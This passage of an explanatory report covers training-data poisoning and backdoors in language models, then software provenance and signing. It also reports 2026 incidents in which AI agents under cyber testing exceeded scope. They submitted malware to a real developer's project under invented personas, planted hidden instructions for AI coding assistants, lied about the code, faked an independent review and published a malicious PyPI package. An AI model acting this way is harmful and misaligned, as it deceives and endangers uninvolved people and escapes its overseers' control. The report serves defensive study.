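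Further runs by Hu and colleagues make the effect of model size look less certain. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8% over 32 tries, while the 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion, reached 0.8%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model also scored higher than the models of its size in the main experiment, which were trained on ten times as many poisoned documents but also on more clean text. If this result holds up, clean data can dilute a complex backdoor even though it did not dilute the gibberish one. But each of these was a single run, and results vary widely between runs.

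The difference in planted behaviour is probably the more important explanation. Clean fine-tuning teaches a model how to answer ordinary questions, which may correct a preference that affects ordinary answers. A trigger hardly ever appears in clean data, so the same training includes few examples that would correct the behaviour it sets off. Both results could be right if larger models learn more from each example, because they might then pick up a triggered backdoor more easily and also lose an untriggered preference more completely.

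Other work on triggered backdoors mostly agrees with Hu and colleagues. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that it took fewer poisoned fine-tuning examples to backdoor a model with 7 billion parameters than one with 1.5 billion. According to Souly and colleagues, *Sleeper Agents* also found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. Part of the reason may be that a very small model is too weak to carry out the planted action reliably.

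To settle the question, researchers could plant both a triggered command and an untriggered preference in the same models, across a wide range of sizes. They would train one series on a fixed amount of text and another on an amount that grows with the model, give all of them the same post-training, and repeat each run several times. The type of behaviour would be the explanation if the command became more persistent with model size while the preference faded, and the amount of data would be the explanation if the trend changed between the two series. Repeating pretraining at many sizes is expensive, which is why Hu and colleagues ran most of their smaller-dose tests only once.

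### Filtering and clean retraining

A developer can try to remove poison before training. The filters in the study by Graf and colleagues rejected almost 95% of the pages with planted comments, but they rejected nearly as many pages with ordinary comments, because they selected for quality and did not detect the poison. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran three published sets of poisoned examples, and clean versions of them, through public filters. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

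Boisvert and colleagues tested four models that screen data for harmful content, and these did little better. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned traces. One caught 69% of the web traces that contained hidden instructions, with no false alarms, but more than 300 poisoned examples remained, enough to have an effect.

Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter must catch nearly all the poison to be useful, though their results are a little more encouraging. In their single runs with the rare trigger, cutting the poison from 500,000 documents to 50,000 reduced the 32-try rate from 20.0% to 0.8%, so a filter that missed a tenth of the poison would have prevented most of the harm. In fine-tuning, the sharp thresholds mean that an imperfect filter could prevent the harm or have no effect, depending on how much poison the attacker supplied.

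Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the kind of gibberish Souly and colleagues used, but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims.

Another defence is to keep training the model on clean data and hope that the backdoor fades. The results are mixed:

- In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that fine-tuning had planted.
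- In the study by Hu and colleagues, clean preference training and reinforcement learning left the everyday trigger as effective as before.
- Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned agents on thousands of clean examples, and the attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Three rounds of reinforcement learning improved the agents' work but left the backdoor at 99.6%.

Clean training seems to work best when it directly contradicts the planted behaviour. The backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning* made the model comply with harmful requests, and the clean data trained it to prefer harmless answers. Boisvert and colleagues rewarded agents only for completing tasks, so an agent that leaked data while completing its task was still rewarded. Contradiction doesn't explain every case, since the German backdoor faded during training on unrelated clean text.

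Retraining from scratch without the poisoned documents would work, but the developer would first have to identify them. Testing the finished model may not help, because ordinary benchmarks did not distinguish Pallakonda and colleagues' poisoned models from clean ones. Sampling the poisoned models' output with unusually high randomness did expose the backdoor, and anyone who has a model's weights can try this. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

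### Who is an insider for data

The maintainer of a public dataset is clearly an insider, as Lasse Collin and Jia Tan were at xz, because the project knowingly gave the maintainer the right to change its data. A maintainer can add or alter documents directly, and a developer who trusts the dataset may not filter it again. Signed dataset records could at least show who made a change.

Contractors who write or label examples and companies that sell traces are insiders for the data they supply, because the developer knowingly asked for it. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the web.

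Poisoning by a contractor seems to deserve more attention. In the customer-service test, 100 bad traces among about 4,000 were enough for the attack to work, and one busy contractor could supply that many. The attack would be riskier for a contractor than for someone posting under an invented name, because a contractor usually has a contract and a payment record, and other people may check the work. But the screening models did poorly, so a check might easily miss the bad traces.

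Someone who writes a web page is an outsider, since nobody has granted that person any right over the training data, and perhaps nobody knows that the page is in it. The same applies to someone who runs a website where a teacher model records its traces. The access premise holds easily for these people, as it does for people who write skills, but they have much less control than an insider. They can't choose whether the developer collects their text, how much of it survives filtering, or what the model learns.

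Someone who publishes a poisoned model is an insider only in their own project. A developer who builds an agent on that model has given the publisher no rights and is in much the same position as someone who installs a stranger's package.

### Deliberately bad data on the public web

Some opponents of AI already publish defective text for crawlers to collect. Zhang and colleagues studied tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time, and Poison Fountain, a service that supplies text and code that look normal but often contain errors.

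The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers build their training data. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 564 different documents from three such sites, 550 of them from tarpits. The researchers also searched two monthly portions of FineWeb, a released training dataset, and found one tarpit page from early 2025 among more than 443 million documents.

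Code from Poison Fountain would be harder to keep out. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 66.5% of the code documents had a defect such as broken logic. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public set of filters for training data, close to the 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub. The filters check whether code is well formed, not whether it is correct. The test examined what would happen if someone uploaded the code to public repositories, and it doesn't show that the code has reached a training dataset that way.

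These documents are bad data, and nothing suggests that they contain backdoors. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on them, and one page among 443 million is very unlikely to have a noticeable effect. The finding still confirms that deliberately defective text can pass from a website into a released dataset.

The studies described here report no backdoors from poisoned data in deployed frontier models (the most capable models in use), but they didn't search those models for any. The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that there are none. Outsiders usually can't inspect these models' weights or training data, and without the trigger they might use a poisoned model for years without noticing anything unusual.

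Anthropic argues that data poisoning somewhat favours the developer over the attacker, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can then examine both the data and the trained model. A developer who finds a suspicious group of documents can test whether the model has learned what they teach.

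## AI agents as contributors of malicious code

People planted the flaws in xz, LiteLLM and the ClawHub skills. In 2026, AI agents also tried to get malicious code into public software, in some cases while their operators believed the agents were attacking only simulated targets. The fullest account of such an attempt comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what new AI models can do.

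### The AI Security Institute incident

AISI measures hacking skill by asking an agent to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, called a cyber range. From 25 to 28 July 2026, it tested seven models in 122 runs on two ranges, one of them new and harder. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one line of activity by a single agent.

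That agent, which used Mythos 5, worked for 34.5 hours. Gooding describes in *UK Cyber Test* how it searched the public internet for words from the fictional scenario and found two developers unconnected to the test. By coincidence, one developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in the test machine's records. The agent concluded that a computer inside the simulated network would install myNetwork, a small project by this developer, and that malicious code in the project would therefore give the agent access to the network.

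The agent sent myNetwork a pull request that fixed a bug and also contained malware. It invented several people, wrote to the developers under false names and urged them to accept and release the change. It also left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's discussions. AISI could not establish whether the developers opened the files the agent sent them.

According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas with no role in the project, publicly warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent denied this, altered the code and described the malware as an accidental leftover from testing. Using a second account, the agent claimed to have independently reviewed the change and found it safe. Demir did not know he was arguing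 with an AI agent, and the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the pull request.

Demir's test was itself somewhat risky. Gooding reports that the agent could briefly run commands inside Demir's isolated environment, though it did not escape or obtain any credentials.

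AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. They stopped all the runs within an hour. The staff had noticed the data through general security monitoring, and AISI had no real-time monitoring of the agents' individual actions.

Agents in other runs found and used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left in public places. In one run, an agent got code to execute in at least 53 containers that GitHub operates, although AISI found no sign that it got any further. When GitHub suspended the account, the agent appealed while posing as a human.

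AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

### The test conditions

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed, and had switched off the filters that model developers use to block cyberattacks. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs on the harder range, it also mistakenly gave them the instructions for the easier range. According to Gooding, this error put the intended entry route out of bounds in the two most serious runs, so an agent that obeyed the instructions may have had no way to succeed. AISI thinks the error contributed to the behaviour but does not fully explain it, because agents acted similarly in some runs with correct instructions.

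Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and missing filters. Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, concluded from AISI's published prompt that the models found loopholes in the rules but broke none. Both criticisms of the test are reasonable, but a human security tester would hardly need a rule against tricking strangers into running malware. AISI says such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for safety-trained models.

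Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

### What the agent took to be real

In August, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The agent's written reasoning gives mixed evidence. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent judged that GitHub was "genuinely real", but the agent still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise.

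In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5 from submitting the malicious change. They took a summary of the agent's work from just before the submission and added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they let the agent continue, with a simulator answering its commands so that nothing reached the internet. In separate trials, they asked it directly whether the attack would hurt anyone.

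Once the researchers had added about four facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every trial, even when they had added all 16 facts. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 trials.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning".

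The replays started with an attack already under way, which may have made it easier for the agent to continue than to stop, and a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect how it reached a decision. Despite these limits, the replays make an honest mistake a less likely explanation. If the agent had only lacked information, adding 16 facts should have changed what it did as well as what it said.

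AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review. METR (2026) has published a report on another incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The detailed analyses of the AISI incident so far come from AISI, which ran the test, and the company that built the model.

### Other models in the same position

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which an agent could attack an uninvolved third party. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a third party, and the main reasons it gave when it did not.

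| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
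| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 stopped at practical obstacles and might go ahead where there are fewer of them. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low, because the model ran out of space for its text in 153 of 200 runs. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

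The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret. These models more often recognised that their conduct was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. In Anthropic's own simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 did worst of the three in both sets of tests, but the newer models' rates vary so much between exercises that neither figure can be used to estimate their behaviour in ordinary work.

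### A malicious package on PyPI

The AISI agent needed a maintainer to accept its code. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic ran with an outside partner, Mythos 5 published malicious code without asking anyone.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an agent that published a malicious package on the real PyPI during an evaluation. The prompt told the agent that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The agent found instructions in a fictional company's files to install a Python package that did not exist. It published the malicious package under that name, expecting the company's simulated computers to install it.

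The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's automatic checks removed it, and in that time 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. The agent obtained that company's credentials and used them to get into its database.

In July, Anthropic called the incident closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the agent had appeared to believe that everything was simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its staff showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the agent's commands one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, whereas the agent had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of its actions during the incident. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

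A further experiment by Anthropic suggests why warnings may fail over a long task. The agent stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to attack only the named targets came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder.

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems were security companies' scanners, which install unfamiliar packages to examine them. If so, no ordinary user installed the package. The agent published it easily, but the name was new and no real program depended on it. LiteLLM's attackers reached tens of thousands of installations because they took over a package that people already used.

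### The RubyGems packages

In May 2026, someone flooded RubyGems, the public registry for the Ruby programming language, with junk packages. The registry stopped accepting new users for about four days. Security researchers could not work out the purpose, since many of the packages only collected public information from British local government websites.

The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports that in September, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx attributed a set of RubyGems packages to a large group of OpenAI agents. According to their published account, the agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May and another 83 on 18 June. The agents apparently made a service that builds documentation for Ruby packages run their code, so that they could use its servers to fetch web pages for a research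 task.

Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed "oai" as their author. Anyone could have chosen those letters, so on their own they are weak evidence of a link to OpenAI. Stronger evidence is that the agents that uploaded the June packages sought 49 of the same files as OpenAI agents that had taken over a German wiki in May, and that many of the packages relied on the same web service the wiki agents had used.

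OpenAI published a notice about RubyGems on 11 September. Järviniemi and colleagues cite it as part of OpenAI's collection of misalignment reports and count the case among the incidents involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI would have had little reason to include the case in that collection if it denied that its models were involved.

The case matters mainly for its scale and because the public did not know for four months that the "attacker" was probably a set of agents trying to look things up. The agents did not plant a flaw in software that other people use, and they don't seem to have targeted anyone who might install the packages.

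### Useful changes from an AI-run account

None of these agents had first earned anyone's trust. In February 2026, an AI-run GitHub account named Kai Gritun came closer by sending useful changes to open-source projects, some of which maintainers accepted. There is no sign that the changes were malicious, and having a change accepted is a long way from receiving the right to publish releases. But Jia Tan also began at xz with small, useful patches.

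Later that month, an automated account called hackerbot-claw targeted the build pipelines of public projects. It also used pull requests, but it did not need anyone to accept them, because some badly configured pipelines run code from a proposed change before a maintainer has read it. An attacker who finds such a pipeline does not have to spend time gaining the maintainers' trust.

Outsiders can't easily tell how closely a person was directing either account. For the projects, it made little difference.

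### The cost of building trust

The xz attack took more than two years of mostly legitimate contributions and at least two apparently invented supporters, all to compromise one project. Few attackers would put in that much effort. If agents can do the work, one person might build reputations in hundreds of small projects at once and wait to see which maintainers hand over publishing rights. The argument that AI reduces the effort such attacks require depends on several steps, some with better evidence than others.

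Agents can write changes that maintainers want. Kai Gritun's accepted changes are evidence of this, and the AISI agent also included its malware in a plausible bug fix. Language models can also cheaply do the chores that made up much of Jia Tan's work. However, nobody has reported an agent becoming a maintainer and then abusing the position.

An agent can't speed up the wait for trust, because maintainers judge newcomers partly by how long they have been around. But it can wait in many places at once at almost no cost. The most serious AISI run lasted 34.5 hours, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so there is no public example of an agent pursuing a hidden aim for months. A long campaign could, however, be split across several runs. Agents at AISI left instructions that later agents followed. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's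 HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one agent in the Hugging Face incident handed its accumulated work to a successor with a larger computing budget. A human attacker could also keep the notes and restart the agent whenever necessary.

Agents have also posed as their own supporters, but the one well-documented attempt failed. The AISI agent's second account defended a newcomer with no history in the project, and it appeared after Demir had identified the malware, though it still made him doubt what he had seen. The accounts that pressed Lasse Collin to accept help with xz did so almost two years before the backdoor existed. The failure at myNetwork is therefore poor evidence about how a maintainer would respond to patient, friendly pressure from several accounts.

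The most dramatic evidence is for the step of working on many projects at once. More than 2,000 packages reached RubyGems in two days, and Axios reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents found one another on a message board and that roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. But those agents were conspicuous, and a campaign modelled on xz would have to stay quiet. Accounts run by the same model may also resemble one another in wording, timing and choice of targets. A defender who identified one could look for the rest, as Kitts and his colleagues did when they matched the RubyGems packages to the wiki.

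Contributions may also earn less trust as they become cheap to produce. A long record of good patches impressed Collin because few people would do that much unpaid work without caring about the project. If anyone can produce such a record for a small fee, maintainers have less reason to treat it as a sign of commitment. Some will give it less weight, but others may be so short of help that they accept it anyway. Gooding expects overstretched projects to struggle if agents repeat the AISI agent's methods across many repositories.

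AI agents have built reputations and worked at scale, but in separate cases, and they have invented support without success. An agent that combines all three over many months and withholds its malicious change until it has the right to publish is still an extrapolation.

### Whether test conditions and ordinary caution answer the worry

The AISI and PyPI incidents happened in hacking tests with safeguards switched off. Anthropic reports that the filters on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. These are good reasons not to expect an ordinary coding assistant to invent supporters for its pull requests.

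The unusual set-up of AISI's tests is less reassuring when someone wants an agent to attack strangers. That person would recreate much of the set-up on purpose by choosing a model without filters, giving it internet access and telling it to persist. The tests provide little evidence of how often agents attack strangers unasked in normal use, but fairly direct evidence of what an agent can do when nothing stops it. The person would still have to find a capable model whose safeguards they could remove or avoid.

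Ordinary caution stopped the malicious change at myNetwork. A stranger read the code, tested it in isolation and told the maintainer, who refused it. The project was fortunate that he took this much trouble over a small repository. The agent also made his job easier by putting malware in its first contribution. The slower method used on xz avoids this mistake.

Tracing the account to its operator would have helped a maintainer less than usual, because the operator was a government institute that meant no harm and did not know what its agent was doing. Identity checks and the threat of penalties work on people who know what they are submitting. A project that receives code from agents can't assume a change is safe just because the agents' operators mean well.

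## Records of origin and what they prove

Provenance is a record of where a piece of software, a model or a dataset came from and how someone made it. When people call a package "verified", they often run together four questions that such a record might help to answer:

- Who published it?
- Which source did it come from?
- What does it contain?
- Is it safe to use?

A good answer to one question may reveal little about the others. Anyone who downloaded xz 5.6.0 in February 2024 could have confirmed that an authorised maintainer had published it, but it still contained a backdoor. Conversely, a package with no records may be safe.

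### Checksums and signatures

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone changes the file. An operator can put the checksum of every tested package in a lockfile, and the installer will then reject any other file. PyPI warns that a list of package names and version numbers doesn't give this protection. But a checksum only shows that two files are the same, so an operator who recorded the checksum of a malicious LiteLLM release would get that same release every time.

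A digital signature helps establish who published a file. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key was used to sign this exact file. Users still need to know whose key it is. PyPI (2024) found that neither the registry nor its users could verify many of the signatures that maintainers had uploaded. A thief who copies the secret key can sign malicious files until the owner notices the theft.

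Sigstore is a free service that lets people sign files with an existing login, so they don't have to keep a secret key for years. A person or build pipeline proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a short-lived certificate. The signature then goes into a public log that nobody can alter without detection. Users don't need to find and trust a project's key before they can check that its pipeline signed the file. LiteLLM switched to Sigstore in November 2026, a few weeks after the October attack.

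### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing uses the same kind of login to control who may upload a package. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and automated workflow may publish it. When that workflow runs, the code host, such as GitHub, issues a signed token that identifies the workflow. The registry checks the token and issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes. The pipeline therefore holds no long-lived publishing credential like the one attackers stole from LiteLLM in March.

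PyPI introduced this system in April 2023. RubyGems followed that December, the Rust registry crates.io and npm in July 2025, and the .NET registry NuGet in September 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). Some ecosystems still lack it. On 30 November 2026, *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM* (Braden, 2026) proposed adding it to Swift's package manager, which supports only long-lived registry credentials.

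The system can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about where a file came from. On PyPI, an attestation links a file to a repository, a workflow and often the exact version of the code, and PyPI rejects any attestation it can't verify. npm creates one automatically, although publishers can turn this off (GitHub, 2025). An attestation therefore helps show who published a file and what source it came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that most such schemes don't prove which registry delivered the file, which matters to a company that installs packages from several registries or internal copies.

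In October 2026, the security company Bloom Security reported a weakness in npm's trusted publishing. Before a project's first release through the system, npm did not check the repository's identity strictly enough, so it might have accepted a release from someone other than the package's owner. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). Bloom had told npm's owner, GitHub, in June, and GitHub announced a change on 2 October.

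The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that a new npm publishing configuration now expires unless the project publishes successfully within 48 hours, and that the first release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. It is unknown whether anyone exploited the weakness. A malicious release could have had a valid attestation, but it would have named the wrong repository. Users therefore need to check both whether an attestation is valid and which repository it names.

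### How far to trust the build system

An attestation is only as reliable as the system that produced it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of graded requirements for build systems. Level 1 requires a record of the build. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign that record. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from interfering with one another or accessing its signing credentials.

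On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious releases across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. They had run their own code inside the project's release pipeline, so the releases carried attestations that correctly named TanStack's repository and workflow. SLSA (2026) disputes some reports that the packages met its level 3, because the build service had not isolated the builds properly. npm's built-in records reach only level 2, and SLSA argues that a real level 3 service would have blocked the attack.

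Even a level 3 service would build malicious code if someone put it in the source. SLSA therefore has separate requirements for source code, with records of who made a change and whether the required review took place. SLSA also points out a much simpler warning sign in the TanStack case, where both pipeline runs that released malicious packages failed. An alert for releases from failed runs could have revealed the attack within minutes.

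### Rebuilding a package from its source

Someone who doesn't trust a project's build system can check a package against its source by building it again and comparing the results. A build is reproducible if another person gets an identical file from the same source, tools and instructions. Linux distributions such as Debian build packages on their own machines and keep records of each build. On npm and PyPI, maintainers build packages wherever they like, and the registry may have no record of how.

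*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) examined how often an outsider could automatically rebuild a package and match the published version, using 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems. Between 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds matched, depending on the registry. Rebuilds that differed only in harmless details, such as dates or documentation, counted as matches.

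The share for all packages would be lower, because the test excluded packages without a public repository. Between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages had no valid link to a source repository. For the packages tested, the main difficulty was finding the exact version of the source. Most of the remaining mismatches had ordinary causes, such as a newer version of a build tool. For now, a failed match is weak evidence of tampering, because so many untampered packages also fail.

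Whether a rebuild matches also depends on which files people treat as the source. Anyone who rebuilt xz from its malicious release archive rather than its repository would have reproduced the backdoor.

### Lists of components, signed models and datasets

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, usually with their versions, and so gives a partial record of what the program contains. Once PyPI had confirmed that LiteLLM 1.82.7 was malicious, an operator with accurate lists could search them for that version without inspecting every machine. The day before, the lists would not have shown that the version was malicious.

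SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, also have fields for models and datasets. A list that uses these fields, often called an AI bill of materials, can name the base model behind a fine-tuned one and the data used to train it. A company can check a list of packages against the files on a machine, but nobody can recover a complete list of training data from a model's weights, so a reader has to trust the list's author.

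The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. A large model usually consists of many files, so the tool calculates a checksum for each and signs the whole set, either through Sigstore or with a stored key. A user can then check whether anyone has replaced or altered a file since the developer signed it. This helps against a person who passes off an altered copy as the original, but not against a backdoor from poisoned training data, because the developer would unknowingly sign the poisoned weights.

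The publisher of a dataset can sign its files in the same way. This is most useful when the dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses and developers download the pages later. A checksum from the time of collection shows whether a page has changed since then, although pages also change for harmless reasons. A fuller record would include when someone collected each page, which filters it passed and who edited the dataset afterwards, but it still would not show whether the page's author was honest.

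Skills have a similar gap. A signature on the money-radar skill would not have covered the product list on its author's website, so the author could have edited the list without invalidating the signature.

### How many packages have records

Estimates of adoption vary because some measure the share of uploads and others the share of packages. In 2025, more than 20% of file uploads to PyPI came through trusted publishing, and 17% had an attestation, according to PyPI (2025). More than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing. Solarin and colleagues found a record of origin for the latest version of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry.

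Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, examined npm packages that release new versions regularly and found signed provenance for 51.4% of popular ones and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. These figures are compatible because registries contain many abandoned packages that will never have an attestation, while active projects account for most uploads and are more likely to adopt new systems.

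An attestation protects users only if somebody checks it. Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, has had an optional rule that blocks a release with weaker records than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories with the rule turned on. In his tests, it blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. Of those 16 popular packages, 14 failed because the rule blocked a single old release, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand in 2023. More than a third of the repositories with the rule had exceptions to it.

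Agents make automatic checks more important because they install packages themselves. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. The estimate comes from a few dozen organisations and may not hold elsewhere, but people are unlikely to compare the records by hand at anything like that rate.

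### What the records would have exposed

Better records would have exposed some planted flaws more easily than others.

| Case | Would checking signatures or attestations have exposed it? | Would comparison with the source have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| xz | No, an authorised maintainer signed the release | Possibly, but harmless differences were common |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No, earlier releases had no attestations either | Yes, the public repository was clean |
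| agent-framework | No, the last clean release had no attestation | Yes, the repository did not contain the malware |
| A poisoned web page | No, its author can sign false text | No, there is no earlier source to compare |

Automatically comparing xz's release archive with its repository might have drawn attention to the altered build script in the archive. If distributions had accepted only archives built automatically from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to put the script in the repository, where others could see it. But most of the backdoor was already there and nobody had noticed it, so this rule would have made the attack riskier without preventing it.

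For LiteLLM, comparing the published packages with the code repository would have given the best evidence. Willison noticed an even simpler sign, that the malicious versions had no corresponding release on GitHub. After the attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with their source code and confirmed that all were clean. An outsider could have made the same comparison for the malicious versions within minutes of their release, but nobody was doing this routinely.

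Attestations could have helped if LiteLLM had used them before the attack. Brett Cannon, who designed a lockfile format for Python, explains in *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* that the format can record which pipeline published each package. If that information disappears from an update, a reviewer has a reason to investigate. LiteLLM adopted attestations after the attack, but Santos-Grueiro counted 56 harmless releases without them in the next 90 days, so a missing attestation was still a poor warning sign during that period.

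Microsoft's agent-framework had the same problem in November. SafeDep found no attestation for version 1.26.0, the last clean release, so the lack of one for the two malicious versions did not set them apart. However, each release from 1.20.0 to 1.26.0 consisted of an installable package and a source archive, while the malicious versions had only the installable package. A registry or installer could check for such changes automatically, but an attacker who knew about the check could easily supply both files.

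A record of origin could not have exposed a poisoned web page, because the problem is in what the author wrote. But if a developer had already identified one poisoned page, a record could help them find others from the same site or period.

Santos-Grueiro studied 1,654 npm packages that attackers compromised since April 2023. Only 289 of them (17.5%) had published provenance or used trusted publishing before the attack, so pnpm's rule, which checks for a loss of such evidence, could not have flagged the rest. The share is uncertain because a few large campaigns account for many of the packages. Attackers also released 119 malicious versions through projects' own trusted publishing, and the rule would have accepted all of them.

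In his reconstruction of 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, waiting one day before installing a new release would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious versions, while pnpm's rule would have blocked 17. The rule adds the most protection when a malicious release stays available for longer than the delay.

### A valid record for a malicious change

The main objection to relying on provenance is that a trusted insider's malicious change still gets a valid record. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* gives the example of a maintainer who adds malicious code to a project and publishes it through the normal pipeline. The attestation would be correct, since the package did come from that project. Jeff Williams, a security specialist quoted by ReversingLabs, considers trusted publishing the biggest improvement in npm's security but says npm's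 measures can't deal with malicious insiders or compromised maintainers.

An outsider who gains an insider's access can exploit the same limit. In October 2026, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. On 1 June, attackers used a maintainer's compromised account to release malicious versions of more than 30 Red Hat packages. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reports that npm accepted them with valid attestations.

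Defenders of provenance reply that it makes people accountable. Accountability works best for a company's employees and contractors, whose real names the company knows. A record of xz's releases would have led to the name Jia Tan, and the public investigation has not got past that name since 2024. The records for the Red Hat packages lead to a maintainer who was probably a victim. Accountability may therefore deter an insider with a job to lose, but it does little against someone with an invented name or a stolen account.

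Records of origin can help investigators trace an attack faster. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that responders could audit the malicious activity because the project used trusted publishing and attestations. The attackers released two bad versions through the project's own workflow, and later two more using an old access token that nobody had cancelled. Only the first two would have had the workflow's attestations, so the records could help investigators see that they needed to close both routes.

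The Red Hat records were similarly useful. npm deleted the malicious versions, but Sigstore's public log still shows where each one came from. The log also contained signs that these were not normal releases, but nobody checked for them in time. BoostSecurity advises users to confirm that a package came from the project's protected release branch, the version of the code that only approved changes can reach.

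Tracing a flaw's origin can shorten an attack and make the clean-up more complete, but it can't undo the theft of a password, which takes seconds. It helps more with a flaw that stays hidden for months, because investigators who find the flaw can look for everything else that came from the same account or pipeline.

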